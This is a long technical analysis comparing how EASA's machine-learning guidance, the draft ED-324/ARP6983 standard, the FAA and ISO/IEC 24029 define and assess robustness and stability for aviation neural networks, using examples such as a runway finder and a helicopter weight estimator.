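Suppose a network tells the crew only whether the runway is long enough, and the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no" at 64 tonnes. With the labels coded as 1 and 0, different answers are a distance of 1 apart. If ε is greater than 1, every classifier passes. If ε is 1 or less, the formula requires identical answers at 63.9 and 64.1 tonnes whenever δ exceeds 0.2. Reducing δ doesn't solve this, because two weights on either side of the limit can always be closer together than δ. Over a continuous range of weights, when ε is 1 or less, only a classifier that always gives the same answer satisfies the formula for every pair.

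The local reading avoids this, provided that the chosen points are far enough from the boundary. Vehicle's simplest option is to require the same class throughout each ball, and a draft ISO/IEC standard likewise defines stability as invariant output under specified perturbations. Another option is to apply the formula to the numerical scores that the network uses to pick its label. If the winning score leads by 0.6 and no score can change by 0.3 or more, the label cannot change. But the lead shrinks to zero near the boundary, and the applicant has to say what is acceptable there. For runway length, a sensible rule would accept only "no" within 0.4 tonnes of the limit.

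EASA's wording makes it hard to leave out the boundary between labels. LM-12 includes singular points, which EASA formally defines to include points where a function is not differentiable. A function that jumps from one label to another is not differentiable at the jump. If the definition applies to the model, an applicant with a classifier is supposed to verify stability at points where it cannot hold.

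### Noise without a hard limit

The formula limits the input change to δ, but sensor noise often has no upper limit. Engineers commonly model it as Gaussian, which makes large deviations rare but possible. The previous section took two grey levels as the largest change that camera noise could cause. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from pixel to pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.5 grey levels, a single pixel exceeds two levels, or four standard deviations, about six times in 100,000. An image has 262,144 pixels, so on average about 17 of them exceed the limit (leaving rounding aside), and the formula with δ = 2 in the maximum norm covers practically no images.

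To cover 99% of images, the applicant needs a δ of about 5.5 standard deviations, or 2.75 grey levels. At 30 frames a second, an image still falls outside the limit roughly every three seconds. Covering all but one image in a billion takes about 7.9 standard deviations. Whatever δ the applicant chooses, the requirement must also include a probability and an account of what happens in the remaining cases. EASA asks for a "representative" disturbance, which doesn't specify the probability.

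In the Euclidean norm, by contrast, the length of the noise is almost always close to 256, so δ = 258 covers practically every noisy image. But the same ball also contains images in which a block of four by four pixels has changed by 64 grey levels each, which looks nothing like sensor noise. The applicant would therefore also be requiring the network to resist small painted marks.

Even in the maximum norm, the formula covers much more than noise. Suppose a corner coordinate shifts by 0.001 pixels for each grey level of change in any pixel, in the positive direction for some pixels and the negative for others. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 mostly cancels out and moves the corner by about a quarter of a pixel. The formula also covers the case where every pixel changes by 0.5 in the most harmful direction, which moves the corner by 131 pixels. An applicant who only needs tolerance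 to noise might do better with a probabilistic requirement that, with noise of the measured kind, the output changes by less than ε in at least a stated share of images. Tests with simulated noise, which EASA anticipates under LM-12, can estimate that share directly, but they can only refute the formula, not prove it.

### What makes stability relevant to safety

Accuracy tests give results at single points, and stability can carry those results to the surroundings. Rearranging the inequality from the cliff example gives

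error at *x*′ ≤ error at *x* + change in the model's output + change in the true value.

The runway finder's three-pixel limit from the previous section is based on this reasoning. The reasoning also assumes that the true corners don't move, which holds for sensor noise because the runway stays where it is. It bounds the error only if each of the three terms has a limit. The applicant must also show how much of the ODD such balls cover and how often the noise exceeds δ.

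This scheme does not cover some safety requirements. A landing-distance prediction should not fall when the aircraft gets heavier, yet a network that satisfies the formula with ε = 10 metres could predict eight metres less for an extra 0.3 tonnes. Ducoffe lists monotonicity in some of the inputs as a property to require of surrogate models, networks that stand in for a slower calculation or a physical system. The same slides express local stability as an upper and a lower limit on each output. If an applicant derives those limits from the true value, staying between them also rules out a constant error. The applicant can also set a wide margin on the safe side and a narrow one on the other.

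EASA can reply that it never meant stability to be sufficient on its own. Under LM-09, the applicant measures the trained model's performance on the test data and uses the result in the safety assessment. Under LM-10, the applicant tests the model against its requirements and confirms that the test cases cover all of them. A constant function would fail these checks, as would a runway finder that is always 40 pixels off. In the summary of its joint project with Collins Aerospace, EASA also lists stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour as separate things to assess.

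The reply is right about constant functions and large, steady errors. It is weaker for the cliff edge, which may affect so few test points that a good average hides it. LM-10 covers the cliff edge only if the applicant wrote a requirement about it. None of these objectives requires the applicant to check ε against how fast the true quantity changes, or to combine accuracy and stability into a limit on the error. Accuracy tests also cannot determine which norm applies or whether the formula applies to every pair. Slides from EASA's *MLEAP PROJECT* (2023) list aligning the definitions in the concept paper, the two CoDANN reports and the ISO/IEC standards as a research task. Issue 02, published ten months later, left both questions open.

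## What do the SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 documents ask for?

An industry standard could settle some of the questions that EASA left open in Issue 02. SAE and EUROCAE have been preparing one since June 2019, when SAE International (2019) announced its committee G-34. G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 operate as one committee, with members from industry, universities and the authorities. EASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Brazil's aviation authority have liaison officers there. According to SAE International's *SAE Update* (2024), members had by then presented work mapping the objectives in EASA's draft of Issue 02 to the committee's own objectives.

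The committee has published two reports, neither of which sets requirements for applicants. The requirements are planned for a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Anyone could register to read the draft during a 45-day consultation in August and September 2025, but it is not freely available now. Most public information about it comes from the committee's slides and from papers by companies that have begun to work with it.

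### The statement of concerns and the taxonomy

The first report is a statement of concerns. EUROCAE's edition, ER-022, is dated December 2020, and SAE International's edition, *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), is dated 30 April 2021. The committee reviewed the existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems, assessed whether they were compatible with typical machine-learning development, and outlined what a new standard would need. AIN (2021) reported that it also surveyed AI techniques and proposed uses in the air and on the ground.

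Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the conclusion that traditional assurance methods cannot give enough confidence in a learned function by themselves. Two of the concerns they list bear directly on robustness. Gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour, and conventional verification is less able to predict or detect it. Suppose the training data for the runway finder included no images of wet runways. A reviewer could find a missing case in hand-written code by reading it, but inspecting the network would not reveal this omission. If the test images come from the same flights as the training images, they have the same gap, and the network can pass every test.

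Bezzecchi and colleagues add that it is hard to show acceptable performance on data unlike the training data, and that differences between the training computer and the aircraft's computer can introduce subtle discrepancies. Their summary does not define robustness or give a way to measure it.

The second report, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), is a taxonomy of AI techniques that companies might use in aeronautical products. EUROCAE publishes it as ER-027. SAE describes the report as "not intended to provide guidance, objectives, or safety considerations", so it gives applicants vocabulary but no robustness criteria.

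### A moving publication date

The standard itself is late. When EUROCAE (2024) announced the taxonomy, SAE's director of standards expected the committee to finish its process document in 2025, and EUROCAE for a time listed 31 December 2025 as the target. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification* reported that the committee then completed Draft 7 at a meeting in Brussels. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft for comment on 1 August.

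That same month, the committee gave the FAA a presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which showed a second SAE ballot planned for March 2026 and publication for June. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter instead. In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. At the start of December, EUROCAE's latest news included no announcement of its publication.

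The document's title has also changed. StandICT.eu's *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists it under its earlier number, AS6983, as a "process standard". The August 2025 slides called it "guidelines", and the current EUROCAE title has "considerations". SAE uses AS for aerospace standards and ARP for aerospace recommended practices. The softer label may not weaken the document much, because ARP4754B, the usual guide to developing aircraft systems, is also a recommended practice.

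The committee wants authorities to recognise the document as a means of compliance, and *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a study of neural network hardware, says they are expected to. EASA has already referred to the draft in NPA 2025-07, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency worried that the standard might not be ready in time for its rulemaking. Publication at the end of 2026 would still come before the EASA Decision scheduled for 2027.

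EASA also requires the standard to serve both aircraft products and air traffic management, cover machine-learning constituents from end to end, and reflect a wide range of industry practice based on several use cases. EUROCAE now expects the companion report on use cases in June 2027, a year later than the committee had planned as of August 2025. The first applicants may therefore have the standard without worked examples of how to set a robustness requirement.

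### Scope and development steps

According to the committee's slides, the first issue covers only supervised learning, with models that stay fixed in service. It goes no higher than assurance level C and the comparable levels for ground software. An applicant still begins with the usual analysis of what could happen if the function failed, and cannot use the standard if that analysis calls for level A or B. EASA's initial limit for supervised learning is the same, but its Issue 02 also allows unsupervised learning at level D.

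The first issue does not cover human factors or information security, and the committee has set up separate subgroups for them. Leaving out security may affect robustness, because it is unclear whether the first issue would make an applicant test for attacks such as projecting a pattern onto a runway to mislead a camera. EASA explicitly includes adversarial cases under LM-13.

The draft's machine-learning constituent closely resembles EASA's AI/ML constituent. It can contain several items, such as one piece of software that prepares camera images and another that runs the network, or it can be part of a larger item. The applicant's choice of boundary affects any stability requirement. If a noise filter is inside the constituent, the constituent has to tolerate the camera's full noise. If the filter is outside, less noise reaches the constituent, so the applicant has to justify a smaller δ.

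Development follows the same W shape as in EASA's guidance, with much the same steps from requirements and data management to implementation. Engineers build the constituent under the existing standards, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware, and check that the model has kept its performance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft also separates validation from verification. The applicant validates that the requirements and architecture are correct, complete and suitable for their purpose, and verifies that the data sets, data processing and trained model meet those requirements.

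"Validation" here has its usual aviation meaning, unrelated to the validation set that developers use to compare models. For the runway finder, validation would check whether three pixels is the right limit on how far the corners may move, and verification would check whether the network stays within that limit. Validation is therefore a natural place to catch the mistake in the cliff-edge example, where the applicant chose an ε so tight that every accurate model would fail. It is not publicly known whether the committee expects reviewers to compare ε with changes in the true value.

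The committee describes its approach as performance-based because it considers safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Once deployed, a model counts as software and is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. A wrong answer from a conventional program is a defect, but a learned function will return some wrong answers even when it was developed properly, so the agreed thresholds have to separate tolerable errors from defects. This makes the choice of thresholds at least as important as it is under EASA's LM-02.

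### How a helicopter weight estimator applies the draft

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026), from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, gives the fullest public example of requirements written for the draft. It describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight during take-off. Helicopters have no on-board sensor for this, and operators add up deliberately pessimistic figures for the airframe, crew, fuel and load. The network reads 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart, which makes 350 input numbers. The software scales these to lie between 0 and 1. The engineers assumed assurance level C.

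According to the engineers, the draft's requirements for the constituent consist of the ODD and requirements for performance, stability and robustness. The specific formulas and limits come from the engineers and may not be in the committee's text, but they show how experienced applicants interpret it.

For performance, the engineers required the model to have a mean error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight on a test set not used for training, and to account for more than 80% of the variance in weight. It achieved 1.9% and 84.9%. Both figures are averages, so neither limits the error on any single take-off. By itself, the first requirement would allow an error of 20% of the maximum weight on one take-off in ten if the other nine were within 1%. The second penalizes large errors more heavily because it squares them, but it still allows them occasionally.

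#### Generalisation

Valot and colleagues write that generalisation in ED-324 requires the constituent to meet its performance requirements on any data outside the training and test sets. EASA's LM-04 instead concerns the gap between the error in development and the error in operation. Suppose a function may err on at most 3% of inputs. A model with 0.1% errors in training and 2.5% in operation meets the ED-324 definition, but its gap of 2.4 percentage points would breach an LM-04 bound of one point. A model with 5% errors in both has no gap but would fail the ED-324 definition. The draft ED-324 definition is more useful, if Valot and colleagues reproduce it correctly, because the error in operation matters more for safety than the gap.

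No finite test can show that a requirement holds on all future data, so the engineers turned the definition into a confidence requirement. Each performance figure in operation must, with at least 99% probability, lie within 5% of its value on the test set. They checked this with bootstrapping, a method that draws many new samples from the existing test results and recalculates the figure each time. After 10,000 rounds, they put the upper limit for the mean error at 2% of the maximum weight, below the 3.15% the requirement allowed. A simpler calculation, which assumes normally distributed errors, showed that they needed more than 1,811 test samples, and they had 2,110.

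Bootstrapping resamples the flights in the test set, so it cannot reveal a condition that is missing from the set. If no flight in the set took off from a hot, high airfield, 10,000 resamples would not include one either. The 99% applies to flights like those already collected, and the applicant needs the data-management evidence to argue that future flights will be similar.

#### Stability

The engineers distinguish the stability of training, which resembles EASA's learning-algorithm stability, from the stability of the finished model when it runs. For the latter they considered only numerical inaccuracies. Writing *w* for the network and *P* for its list of 350 scaled inputs, they required

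|*w*(*P* + ε) − *w*(*P*)| < 0.001 for every *P* with entries between 0 and 1,

where ε is the smallest step that the computer's number format can represent, added to every entry. (In EASA's formula ε is the limit on the output instead.) If the weight of a particular helicopter can vary by three tonnes, a change of 0.001 corresponds to three kilograms.

The words "for every *P*" make clear that the requirement covers the whole domain, which EASA left open. In other ways the requirement is much weaker than EASA's, which calls for disturbances representative of the ODD, such as sensor noise. A 16-bit format can divide a speed range of 0 to 90 metres per second into steps of a few millimetres per second or less, and real airspeed sensors err by far more than that. A network could meet the requirement and still give estimates that jump by half a tonne when the speed reading is off by one metre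 per second.

The formula also shifts all 350 inputs by the same amount in the same direction. Consider a model whose output is 100 times the difference between two of its inputs. The output stays the same if both inputs rise by ε, but changes by 200ε if one rises by ε and the other falls by ε. A norm-based requirement such as EASA's covers both cases, while the formula misses the second, harmful one.

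They tested the requirement on the training set, the test set and inputs spread across the whole domain, and again used bootstrapping to calculate a 99% confidence limit. The 32-bit floating-point and 16-bit integer versions met the requirement. This is reasonable evidence that large jumps are rare, but testing a sample doesn't show that the requirement holds for every *P*, as it is written.

#### Robustness

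The robustness requirement concerns overflow, which happens when a calculation produces a number too large for its format. For any inputs within their specified ranges, every intermediate result must stay within the range the engineers set for it. This is close to the DO-178C meaning of robustness. It has little in common with EASA's LM-13, where the applicant verifies the model's behaviour in conditions such as fog and on inputs such as out-of-distribution images.

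Here the engineers used a formal method, interval bound propagation. It starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and calculates lower and upper limits on the result of each step. For example, if two inputs lie between 0 and 1, twice the first minus three times the second must lie between −3 and 2. Applying such rules layer by layer gives output limits that hold for all inputs in those ranges, though the limits may be wider than necessary.

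The engineers had to alter the network to get finite limits. The network carries a memory from one moment to the next, and the original design set no fixed upper limit on the values entering that memory. They replaced the relevant functions with clamps, which limit values to between 0 and 1. The memory starts at 0 and can now grow by at most 1 at each of the 25 moments, so it can never exceed 25, whatever the sensor readings. If the change reduces accuracy, the developers train the network further until it meets its performance requirements again.

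The proof covers the entire input domain, but it concerns arithmetic and doesn't bound how much sensor noise can change the estimated weight. Valot and colleagues mention that researchers usually apply interval bound propagation to adversarial training or verification. An applicant could probably use the same kind of tool for EASA's stability property, starting from a small interval around each stored flight instead of the full range. However, the calculated bounds might be too loose to be useful, especially after 25 rounds of memory.

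The case also shows a gap in the draft's scope. The weight estimator has two safeguards against unsuitable inputs. One, which is part of the constituent, applies fixed rules to check that the flight parameters lie within the ODD. The other is a learned detector for unusual data, which falls outside ED-324 because it relies on unsupervised learning. An applicant who needs such a detector to satisfy LM-13 therefore cannot use the first issue of the standard to develop it. EASA's Issue 02 would allow the detector only at level D.

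### Formal methods in the draft

It is uncertain how much formal analysis the committee will ask for. In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, the abstract of a keynote talk, Kirov predicts that formal methods will play a large role in the safety assurance of machine learning on board aircraft. Kirov works for Collins Aerospace, which has experience with such methods. The abstract links them to new technologies for meeting certification objectives but does not say that the draft requires them.

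The draft will probably permit proofs without requiring them. The committee describes its process as objective-based, which normally leaves the choice of method to the applicant. The committee also leaves DO-178C unchanged for the implementation steps, and DO-178C already has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. This is an inference from those two points, and neither shows what credit a proof about a learned model would receive.

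European research may influence what these documents ask for. EASA said in *Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement of the final MLEAP report, that the findings would support its work in WG-114.

### The FAA's position

Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's approach "top-down, standards-first" and the FAA's "bottom-up, applications-first". EASA published general objectives before approving its first applications. The FAA began examining machine learning around 2021 and wants to learn from individual projects. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA plans to keep existing methods where they are sufficient, rely on industry standards as they appear, and start with models that no longer learn once deployed. For anything new, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence in an issue paper, the American counterpart of EASA's Certification Review Item.

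The cruise-altitude network from Collins Aerospace went through this process, and the FAA approved an issue paper that describes an accepted method of compliance and applies to several of its standards for aircraft equipment. Being only one component of a larger program did not reduce the network's assurance requirements. The function is level D and only advises the pilot, so the case sets no precedent for how much robustness evidence a level C function would need.

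The FAA thinks the ED-324 draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the deployed product. In meetings with industry, FAA officials described six characteristics of a trained model. An applicant would write requirements for each and then provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. The last column of the table below pairs each characteristic with the nearest EASA objectives (DM objectives concern data). These pairings are an interpretation, because the FAA and EASA use different terms.

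| FAA characteristic | Meaning | Nearest EASA objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | LM-09 |
| Behaviour | Intended outputs inside the ODD and unintended outputs outside it | LM-10, LM-13 |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of the error in use | LM-04, LM-14 |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | LM-04, in part |
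| Sensitivity | Change in output when something disturbs the input | LM-12, IMP-09 |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid input values by the data | DM-07 |

Sensitivity is the closest match to model stability. Once the applicant has chosen δ and ε, a model either meets EASA's formula or doesn't, whereas sensitivity is a quantity, such as 25 metres of landing distance per tonne. The FAA's definition doesn't specify whether the applicant should report the average over many inputs or the worst case. A network's output might change by 20 metres per tonne at almost every weight but by 2,000 in one narrow band, and the average would look harmless. Only a worst-case figure over the whole domain, which amounts to a Lipschitz constant, would show that the network meets EASA's formula.

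The FAA uses "unintended behaviour" to mean output for inputs outside the ODD. Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of the statement of concerns instead attributes unintended behaviour to gaps in the training data, which can occur well inside the ODD. If the ODD includes wet runways, an applicant following the FAA's definition would have to treat a failure on them as a matter of error or data completeness.

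Learning-algorithm stability has no counterpart among the six characteristics because the FAA focuses on the deployed product. That focus seems right for model stability, which is a property of the function on the aircraft and can be measured there directly. Process evidence is more valuable for gaps in the data. Testing the deployed network won't reveal that wet runways are missing from the data unless someone reviewing the data collection has already noticed.

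The disagreement is partly a matter of degree, since the draft also includes checks on the implemented constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues hope that both authorities will recognise the finished standard, as they did DO-178C. They also recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing US–EU safety agreement, under which each side can accept the other's findings. Their warning about duplicated work is plausible, although all three have employers that would save money if one approval sufficed. In the meantime, they advise companies to prepare for whichever authority's requirement is stricter. For robustness, a company seeking both approvals would need the LM-11 analysis of retrained models for EASA and sensitivity results from the deployed network for the FAA, because neither can replace the other.

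## How closely do the aviation texts match the ISO/IEC robustness standards?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish general standards on the robustness of neural networks as the 24029 series. Their joint AI subcommittee, SC 42, writes them. A company that already follows these standards, perhaps because it also supplies carmakers, will want to know whether EASA would accept the same evidence. The aviation texts and the ISO/IEC standards share much of their vocabulary, but they use several of the same words with different meanings.

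### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that gives background and sets no requirements. It sorts methods for assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on specified data sets, for example how much more often the runway finder errs in fog than in clear air. Formal methods prove that a mathematical property holds over a domain. Empirical methods rely on observation and expert judgement. For example, test pilots could fly fifty approaches with the runway finder and judge whether it behaved satisfactorily, but other pilots might judge differently.

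None of these methods measures robustness as a whole, so ISO/IEC expects assessors to combine them. They first state their goals and metrics, then plan and run the tests, analyse the results and decide. The goals must be specific. "Robust to inputs dissimilar to the training data" is too vague, because the same network could pass or fail depending on which inputs the testers chose. EASA's LM-13 would have the same weakness if LM-02 did not require the applicant to define metrics and acceptable levels.

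ISO/IEC also accepts that a system can be robust without being stable, or stable without being robust. It still calls stability a strong indicator of robustness because stability makes the output more predictable. "Strong" seems too generous, since a runway detector that places every corner 40 pixels too far left is predictable but wrong.

### The four properties in Part 2

Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full international standard on formal methods. It defines four properties a company might want to prove.

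Stability is the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. A company can ask whether the output's variation stays below a threshold, or how large a region of inputs is stable. A stability claim has to hold throughout a specified domain, not just on a set of examples. The company must state at least the domain, the space of output values and the property it expects. ISO/IEC recommends stability for decisions such as classification, where the company knows the right answer is much the same across the domain.

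Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the inputs change. The company sets thresholds for the variation over a stated domain and compares the result with what it already knows about the task. ISO/IEC considers sensitivity especially suitable for networks that return numbers.

By these definitions, stability and sensitivity are opposite ends of one scale. The explanatory notes are meant to distinguish them by the kind of change in the input. In ISO/IEC's 2022 draft, stability meant not responding to noise, and sensitivity meant responding to informative changes. This distinction is sensible because a runway finder should ignore camera noise but follow the runway as it moves across the picture. The published note, however, says that a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output when the change in its input is informative. This contradicts the definition it is meant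 to explain and is almost certainly an editing error, but a company that copied the note into a requirement would be specifying the wrong behaviour.

Relevance is the ranking of the inputs by their influence on the output. The company checks whether this ranking matches the one it requires. For the runway finder, the most influential pixels should lie on the runway's edges and markings, not on a car park next to it. ISO/IEC suggests checking relevance when a human could do the same task and so judge the ranking. Experts may disagree, because two networks with very different rankings can both be acceptable. The company should decide beforehand how to settle disputes, for instance by a vote.

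Reachability concerns whether a system that acts repeatedly in an environment can get from given starting states into a specified set of states. One of ISO/IEC's examples is checking whether an aircraft that follows the advice of a collision-avoidance network can ever collide with another. This requires a model of how the aircraft and its surroundings respond. If the model includes chance, the result is a probability.

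ISO/IEC also distinguishes local properties from global ones, which apply to all possible inputs. EASA's stability formula does not make this distinction, so it is unclear whether the formula applies to every pair of inputs.

### A third part on statistical methods

Parts 1 and 2 are both first editions. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2025) is a draft of Part 3, which covers statistical methods. The British standards body BSI issued its own copy of the draft in February 2026, and by June ISO/IEC listed the vote on it as closed. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered a proposal for a Part 5 that would extend the methods to other kinds of AI.

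Part 3 is the closest of the three to current aviation practice, because EASA mostly anticipates test cases. One method in the draft is to apply a known disturbance and count how often the network fails. Suppose the testers add noise to 10,000 runway images and a corner moves by more than three pixels in 120 of them. The failure rate is 1.2%, so the network passes if the company has set a limit of 2%. But if EASA's stability formula is read as covering all inputs in a set, a single failure would make it false.

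Another method compares performance in expected and unexpected conditions. If the runway finder is right on 70% of clear images and 69% of foggy ones, and the allowed drop is two percentage points, the network would count as robust in fog under the draft, even though it is too inaccurate to use in any weather. An applicant would need a separate accuracy requirement, which EASA provides for under LM-09 and LM-10.

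The draft also describes ways to estimate the smallest disturbance that could change the network's decision, or how strongly the surface formed by its outputs curves. ISO/IEC recommends these methods for comparing models, but advises against using them alone as an absolute assessment. They could help an applicant choose between candidate networks during development, but would not show that the chosen network meets a limit under LM-12.

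### Is EASA's stability the same as ISO's?

The landing-distance network from the earlier example adds 20 metres for every tonne of weight, and the applicant has chosen δ = 0.4 tonnes and ε = 10 metres. If the weight rises from 60 to 60.3 tonnes, the predicted distance correctly rises by six metres, which satisfies EASA's formula. But ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 defines stability as invariant output under specified perturbations. The network is unstable by that definition, even though its output should change because a heavier aircraft needs more runway. EASA's formula is much closer to the draft's definition of sensitivity, which concerns keeping outputs within a certain neighbourhood when inputs vary.

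Part 2 is less strict. It allows a threshold on the variation, so a company could express EASA's formula as either stability or sensitivity. Sensitivity is still the more natural choice for a numerical output.

The match also depends on the range of inputs to which the company applies the threshold. Suppose it requires the predicted distance to vary by no more than 400 metres between 50 and 70 tonnes. The correct network meets this requirement, going from 1,000 to 1,400 metres. A faulty network that returns 1,000 metres up to 60 tonnes and 1,400 metres above that also meets it. But the faulty network violates EASA's formula, because its predictions for two almost equal weights on either side of 60 tonnes differ by 400 metres. To reproduce the formula, the company would have to apply a ten-metre threshold to every interval narrower than 0.4 tonnes.

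For a classifier, EASA's stability does correspond to ISO's. For example, the correct output of the network that determines whether the runway is long enough changes from "yes" to "no" at 64 tonnes. A company could claim ISO stability from 50 to 63.5 tonnes, meaning that the network outputs "yes" throughout that range. With the labels coded as 1 and 0 and ε = 1, EASA's formula requires the same label for any two weights in that range less than δ apart. Since one can get from 50 to 63.5 tonnes in steps smaller than δ, the whole range must have a single label.

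The ISO/IEC version is stronger in that it also covers correctness. A network that outputs "no" for every input satisfies EASA's formula, whereas ISO/IEC has the company check whether a *particular* decision holds, using what it already knows about the expected answer. The claim for 50 to 63.5 tonnes is therefore also a claim that the decision is correct throughout that range.

Sensitivity is also useful for classifiers, because the draft of Part 3 includes variation in the model's confidence. If the network's confidence in "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.6 when the weight rises by 0.3 tonnes, the network is sensitive even though its label is stable. An applicant using EASA's formula would detect this sensitivity only by applying the formula to the scores instead of the labels.

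A supplier's statement that its network is "stable according to ISO/IEC 24029" is therefore not enough for LM-12. The applicant has to find out which definition the supplier used and over what range of inputs. "Sensitivity" also has more than one meaning. The FAA uses it much as Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 does, but Part 1 also uses it for the true positive rate, the share of real positives that a classifier finds. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02) defines variance in terms of sensitivity to small fluctuations in the training data.

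### "Any circumstances" and "all foreseeable conditions"

ISO/IEC and EASA define robustness in nearly identical terms, as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance. ISO/IEC specifies "under any circumstances", while EASA specifies "under all foreseeable conditions".

No system could meet the ISO definition if it is taken literally. For example, a runway finder cannot work with ice covering the lens. ISO/IEC explains that it kept the wording broad to avoid excluding hardware failures. EASA uses a separate term, resilience, for the ability to keep operating after an error or fault.

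Existing aviation guidance on cockpit displays already defines EASA's phrase "foreseeable conditions" as the full environment in which the system is assumed to operate, given its intended function, including non-normal and emergency conditions. A landing after an engine failure is therefore foreseeable even though it is rare. With this definition, the applicant and the authority can agree on a list of conditions, although they may still disagree about what belongs on it. EASA's and ISO/IEC's definitions are closer in practice than they look, because ISO/IEC also expects a company to specify the domain for each claim.

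A more important difference is that EASA counts behaviour in ordinary operation as part of robustness. It divides the robustness of an AI/ML constituent into generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions. ISO/IEC treats behaviour in typical conditions as performance and defines robustness by how performance changes when conditions become atypical or unwanted. The generalisation bound under LM-04 is therefore robustness evidence for EASA but would count as performance evidence under the draft of Part 3.

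Suppose 5% of the runway finder's training images were taken at dusk. EASA's generalisation concerns new images from the same distribution, also with 5% at dusk. If an airline uses the system on a winter schedule with 30% of landings at dusk, the distribution has shifted. ISO/IEC's draft calls coping with this shift "distribution-shift robustness" and describes it as an ability to generalise, whereas EASA would call the winter images out of distribution. The draft is also inconsistent, because it discusses distribution shift under in-domain robustness but elsewhere assigns differently distributed data to out-of-distribution robustness.

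### Domains and outliers

In Part 2, a domain is a set of possible inputs, described by attributes of the environment, whereas EASA's ODD is a set of operating conditions. One entry in the runway finder's ODD might be a distance of three kilometres with visibility of five kilometres. Many different images fit that entry, and a formal proof has to be about the images, so an applicant cannot copy its ODD directly into an ISO stability claim.

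Even the term "bounded" can mislead, because ISO/IEC calls a domain bounded only if it contains a finite number of objects, such as all 8-bit images of a given size. Mathematicians call the range from 50 to 70 tonnes bounded, but it contains infinitely many weights, so it doesn't meet the ISO/IEC definition unless the company counts only the numbers its computer can represent.

EASA and the draft of Part 3 use "outlier" in nearly opposite senses. In the draft, outliers can be rare inputs inside the intended domain, whereas EASA's outliers lie outside the range of at least one ODD parameter. If the runway finder's ODD covers only daylight, an image taken with the sun one degree above the horizon could be an outlier under the draft but would be an edge case for EASA, which would class a night image as an outlier. Without a definition, "robust to outliers" in a test report could refer to either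 kind of input.

### Comparison

The ED-324 column relies on the public descriptions and the helicopter weight estimator, so it may not reflect the committee's exact wording.

| | EASA Issue 02 | ED-324 draft, as far as public | ISO/IEC 24029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions | Applicant writes a requirement; the helicopter engineers used absence of overflow | Maintaining performance under any circumstances |
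| Stability | Small input change causes small output change | Applicant writes a requirement; the helicopter engineers limited the effect of numerical inaccuracies | Output stays the same; Part 2 allows a threshold |
| Sensitivity | No separate property; the stability formula covers much of it | Not public | Extent of output variation, with thresholds |
| Relevance | Not in the robustness objectives; explainability is separate | Not public | Ranking of inputs by influence |
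| Reachability | Not in the robustness objectives | Not public | Whether repeated actions can lead to given states |
| Learning-algorithm stability | LM-11 | Helicopter engineers treated stability of training separately | Not among the four properties |
| Generalisation | Bound on the gap between development and operation | Meeting performance requirements on data outside the training and test sets | Mostly performance; draft Part 3 adds distribution shift |
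| Domain of the claim | ODD of the constituent | ODD | Set of inputs described by attributes |
| Who sets thresholds | Applicant, under LM-02 | Applicant, it appears | The organisation doing the assessment |
| Life-cycle stage | Before training, after training and after conversion | Requirements to implementation | Design to operation; draft Part 3 runs from inception to retirement |
| Evidence | Mostly test cases; formal methods promising | Method probably left to the applicant | Part 2: formal methods; draft Part 3: statistics; Part 1 also describes empirical methods |

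An ISO/IEC standard doesn't come with an authority that reviews the evidence. A company can follow Part 2 and get a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, but someone else has to decide whether the result is good enough for flight.

### What each side lacks

EASA's robustness objectives do not include relevance, so an applicant could satisfy them with a network that uses irrelevant features to locate the runway. For example, if every airport in the data has a car park to the left of the runway, the network might rely on the car park. It would then be accurate and stable on test images from the same airports but fail at an airport without a car park there. Tests on out-of-distribution images might reveal this, but a relevance check could reveal it without images from new airports. An applicant could do that check under EASA's explainability objectives.

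Reachability matters when the network's output affects its next input. If the runway finder steers an autopilot, its error in one image changes where the aircraft is when the camera takes the next. Three-pixel errors may cancel out if they alternate between left and right, but if they are always to the left, they could push the aircraft steadily off the centreline, even though each is within the limit. EASA's stability formula covers one change at a time, so the applicant has to look for such drift when it tests and assesses the whole system.

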